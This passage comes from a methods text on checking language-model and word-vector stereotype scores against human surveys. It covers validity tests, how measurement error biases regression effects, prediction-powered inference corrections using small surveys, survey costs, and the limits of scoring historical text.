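and the highest correlation that even a perfect score could expect is √0.72 ≈ 0.85. These figures are for sentences, but a survey of groups has a similar ceiling, which rises with the number of raters.

Large language models raise a further problem because their training data may include the survey. Fiske and colleagues' ratings have been in print since 2002, so a model that ranks the same groups correctly may be repeating a published result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. A fairer test would use groups that no published survey covers, or a survey newer than the model's training data.

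### Ruling out other explanations

Discriminant validity means that a score is distinct from measures of other things. To test this, a researcher can try to predict the score from the nuisance factors alone:

score = a + b₁ × word frequency + b₂ × topic + b₃ × general favourability + error

If these factors explain most of the variation, the score may not be measuring competence at all. This would not prove the score invalid, though, because real stereotypes are also related to topic and favourability.

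The test of incremental validity, which is more informative, checks whether the score helps to predict the survey ratings once the nuisance factors are in the regression. Suppose the ratings correlate with word frequency at 0.4, and the score correlates at 0.5 with both frequency and the ratings. Frequency alone explains 16 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and adding the score raises this to 28 per cent. If the score's correlation with the ratings were only 0.2, adding it would explain nothing more, because frequency alone would account for a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 between the score and the ratings.

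The gratitude score passed this test even though nuisance factors explained most of its variation. When Li and colleagues added the score to those factors, the chance of ranking a grateful comment above an ungrateful one rose from 96.6 to 98.3 per cent.

A warmth score should also agree better with warmth ratings than with competence ratings. The SBERT scores that Nicolas and Caliskan tested barely did. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found the same weakness in their model's rating of concern about rights, which correlated at 0.18 with survey answers about rights and at 0.16 with answers about explainability.

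It is hardest to rule out that competence scores measure status instead, because the two were very highly correlated in Fiske and colleagues' student ratings. A survey would have to include groups whose status and perceived competence are likely to differ. These might include heirs to large fortunes, who may have more status than perceived competence, and skilled manual workers, who may have less.

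### Known groups and outside outcomes

Earlier surveys give clear predictions for some groups. For example, a competence score should place rich people well above homeless people. Checking this prediction tests known-groups validity, and the test is fairly easy to pass because the groups' survey ratings are so far apart.

A harder version of the test uses both dimensions. Elderly people should score higher than rich people on warmth and lower on competence, and a measure of general favourability would get one of these comparisons wrong. Borderline cases also matter, because most groups in a new study will score closer to the middle of the two scales than to the extremes.

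The protocol's last test is whether the score predicts something outside the text. If employers prefer applicants they see as competent, a competence score should help predict how often applicants from each group get an interview. Li and colleagues also recommend a negative control, an outcome that the concept should not predict. The number of letters in a group's name would be suitable. Common words tend to be short, so a score that predicts name length is probably picking up word frequency.

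### How errors change a result

Researchers often want a stereotype score in order to explain something else, such as how many hostile posts a group receives. Suppose the surveyed stereotype has a true effect of 0.40 on this outcome, with both on a standardised scale, meaning that each has a standard deviation of 1. The score correlates with the survey at 0.6, and the rest of the score is random error. A regression on the score will then find an effect of

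0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24

The effect estimated with the score has the right direction but is too small and harder to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, a study would need about 47 groups with the survey ratings and about 134 with the score. If the error is random, dividing 0.24 by 0.6 recovers the true effect of 0.4.

Now suppose that part of the error comes from word frequency:

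score = 0.6 × stereotype + 0.5 × frequency + random error

Frequency is unrelated to the stereotype here, so the score still correlates with the survey at 0.6. Suppose also that the stereotype has no effect on the outcome, but frequency has an effect of 0.4, perhaps because people post more about groups that they mention often. The regression will find an effect of

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

This looks much like the 0.24 above, although stereotypes have no effect here. Dividing by 0.6 would raise the false effect to 0.33. The researcher cannot tell the two cases apart by checking agreement with the survey, because the correlation is 0.6 in both. Including frequency in the regression would remove the false effect in this example, but only because the researcher knows which nuisance factor to include and can measure it accurately.

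The same error can also hide a real effect. If the true effect of the stereotype is 0.40 and that of frequency is −0.40, the estimated effect of the stereotype is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04.

Errors like this occur in practice. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 codes, the best model's errors were related to characteristics of the people interviewed. Its errors in coding low educational ambition differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that they could reverse the direction of a finding.

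Even highly accurate labels can cause the problem. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) ran a simulation in which 90 per cent of the automatic labels were correct. When they used these labels as the outcome in a regression, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

### Correcting an average with a small survey

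If the researcher can survey some of the groups, the survey can measure the error directly. Suppose a language model rates the competence of 200 groups on a scale from 0 to 1, as it expects a survey to rate them, and its average rating is 0.55. The researcher picks 40 of the groups at random and surveys people about them. For these 40, the model's average is 0.56 and people's is 0.48, which is 0.08 lower. The corrected average for all 200 groups is

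0.55 − 0.08 = 0.47

The general formula is

corrected average = model's average for all groups + average of (survey − model) for the surveyed groups

The corrected average can be unbiased even if the model's ratings are badly biased. If the model rated every group 0.2 higher, its average would rise to 0.75, but the average difference would fall from −0.08 to −0.28, so the corrected average would still be 0.47. To use a word-vector score instead of a model's rating, the researcher would first have to convert it to the survey's scale, for example with a regression fitted to other groups.

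Several methods use this idea. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of real observations with a large set of predictions. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for labelling documents, also allows some items to have a higher chance of selection than others. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to studies that combine human participants with a language model's predictions of how people would respond.

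With a poor model, the simple formula can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone. A later version of prediction-powered inference therefore gives the model a weight, λ:

corrected average = survey average + λ × (model's average for all groups − model's average for the surveyed groups)

With λ = 1, this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it leaves out the model's ratings. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 0.48 + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.56) = 0.475. The best λ is higher when the model's ratings follow people's more closely.

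Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive how much precision the best weight can add. If r is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, surveying 40 of the 200 groups and using the model is as good as surveying

40 / (1 − r² × 160/200)

groups without it. The table compares this with the simple formula, assuming that the model's ratings vary as much as people's.

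| Correlation with survey | Equivalent number of groups, simple formula | Equivalent number of groups, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 114 |

Joseph and Morgan found an average correlation of roughly 0.3 for word vectors. At that correlation, the simple formula loses the equivalent of a quarter of the survey, and the best weight adds the equivalent of surveying only three more groups.

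The gains in real studies have been small. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. Conventional prediction models made the estimated averages as precise as those from a sample 7 to 12 per cent larger, and language models helped less. Hullman and colleagues report that in a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than collecting another 1,275 human decisions would have.

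Those studies predicted the answers of individuals, which vary for many reasons that a model has no information about. The average rating of a group is more stable, so a model might predict it better. Giving the model people's ratings of the group on other traits might also help, since *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth* (2026) reports substantial gains for leading models that received real answers from the same survey.

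### When the correction works

The surveyed groups must be a random sample of all the groups, or the researcher must know each group's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Suppose the researcher instead surveys the 40 best-known groups. People rate them 0.08 lower than the model does, but they would rate the other 160 groups 0.20 lower. The correction still gives 0.47, while the true average is

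0.55 − (0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.20) ≈ 0.37

The model's ratings must also be independent of the survey answers that correct them. A researcher who uses the 40 surveyed groups to choose the best prompt or layer will make the model look more accurate for those groups than for the rest. One solution is to split the surveyed groups into parts and adjust the model for each part using only answers from the others. When human data are scarce, most of them should go to the correction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that this worked better than using most of the data for fine-tuning.

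The survey needs to measure the right thing, because the correction moves the estimate towards the survey's result, including its errors. If participants hide unflattering opinions, the corrected average will be too favourable. If they give their own views, the average cannot show how they think society views the groups.

Finally, the sample must be large enough. Egami and colleagues tested their method on sets of about 500 texts, with correct labels available for 100. In one set, a language model's labels for misinformation were 78 per cent accurate. Confidence intervals based on these labels alone contained the true share of misinformation in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, while the corrected intervals contained it in 96 per cent. The correction made the model's labels usable, but adding them to the 100 correct labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.3 percentage points.

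### Rankings and effects

Correcting the average error does not correct the errors for individual groups. Subtracting 0.08 from every rating leaves their order unchanged, so if the model wrongly ranks immigrants below students, that mistake remains. A researcher who needs a reliable rating for one particular group has to survey people about that group.

The method for correcting an estimated effect for errors in the score depends on whether the score is the outcome or a predictor in the regression. Egami and colleagues designed their method for outcomes, such as whether a post is hateful. In Davani and colleagues' study, the stereotype score was a predictor and the hate label was the outcome. Wei and Zhu cite extensions of prediction-powered inference for predictors that are missing for part of the data.

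One way to correct such an effect is to estimate it with the score for all 200 groups, and then with both the score and the survey ratings for the 40 surveyed groups. Suppose the score gives 0.24 for all the groups and 0.20 for the 40, while the survey ratings give 0.35 for the 40. The corrected effect is

0.24 + (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.39

If the score's effect came only from word frequency, the survey ratings would show an effect near zero, and the correction would remove most of the false effect. But with 40 groups, an effect of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.15, and using a score that correlates with the survey at 0.6 reduces that error only a little. Wei and Zhu also found that predictions generally helped less in estimating regression coefficients than in estimating averages.

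### What a survey costs

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) estimates that a typical survey response might cost several dollars. The raters in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* earned 16 to 22 dollars an hour. The table uses these wages to estimate the cost of surveying people about groups, assuming that each group needs 30 ratings and that a participant can rate ten groups for warmth and competence in eight minutes.

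| Groups | Participants | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 16 | $256–352 |
| 200 | 600 | 80 | $1,280–1,760 |
| 2,400 | 7,200 | 960 | $15,360–21,120 |

These figures leave out platform fees and the researcher's time, and a nationally representative sample would cost more. Even so, it is hard to justify replacing a survey of a few dozen groups with a score. Even with a correlation of 0.6, combining the score with a survey of 40 groups helps only as much as surveying 16 more groups, which would cost about $100 to $140. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to correct a model would be just as happy using the human data alone. Researchers running a study the size of Davani and colleagues', which has 63 group terms, probably would be.

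The score becomes more useful as the number of combinations grows. Twenty nationalities, twenty occupations, three age groups and two genders give the 2,400 groups in the last row. Researchers could survey people about a random sample of these groups to estimate how accurate the score is overall, then use the score for the rest. They can also use scores to choose which groups or traits to include in a survey, where a mistake does little harm because the results still come from people's answers.

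### Decades that nobody can survey

Researchers cannot survey Americans of 1900 about how competent they considered Irish immigrants, but they can compute a vector score from surviving text of the period as evidence. Without survey answers from a random sample of those Americans, however, they cannot use such a sample to correct the score or measure its error directly.

Correcting the scores with today's surveys would not solve this. Egami and colleagues exclude cases where the documents being studied come from a different population than the documents people can label. Between 1900 and 2026, word meanings changed, different people wrote and published, and groups became more or less common in print. Each of these changes can affect a score's error, so a close match between scores and surveys today is weak evidence that the scores for 1900 are accurate. *Validating language models as study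 participants* (2025) makes a similar point about simulated participants, arguing that success on some tasks does not show that they will succeed on related ones.

Researchers can partly check the scores against old surveys, such as the Princeton checklists. Garg and colleagues' vectors agreed with the checklists only modestly, and the checklists recorded the views of students at one university. Old surveys are most useful for testing whether a score follows changes between surveyed years. For earlier decades or groups that no survey covered, researchers have to assume that the relationship between text and belief was the same as in the surveyed years and groups.

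Several of the protocol's tests still work without a survey. A researcher can train separate vectors on newspapers, novels and letters from the same decade and check whether the scores agree. The researcher can also calculate how common each group's name was and test whether the score predicts things it should not. Historical records can provide an outcome to compare with the scores, such as jobs that employers advertised as closed to Irish applicants. Passing these tests would rule out some errors, but it would not show how many people held the stereotype.

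A current language model asked to answer as an American of 1900 may reproduce a modern view of the past, because it has also learned from what later writers said about the period. Researchers cannot survey people from 1900 to correct its answers.
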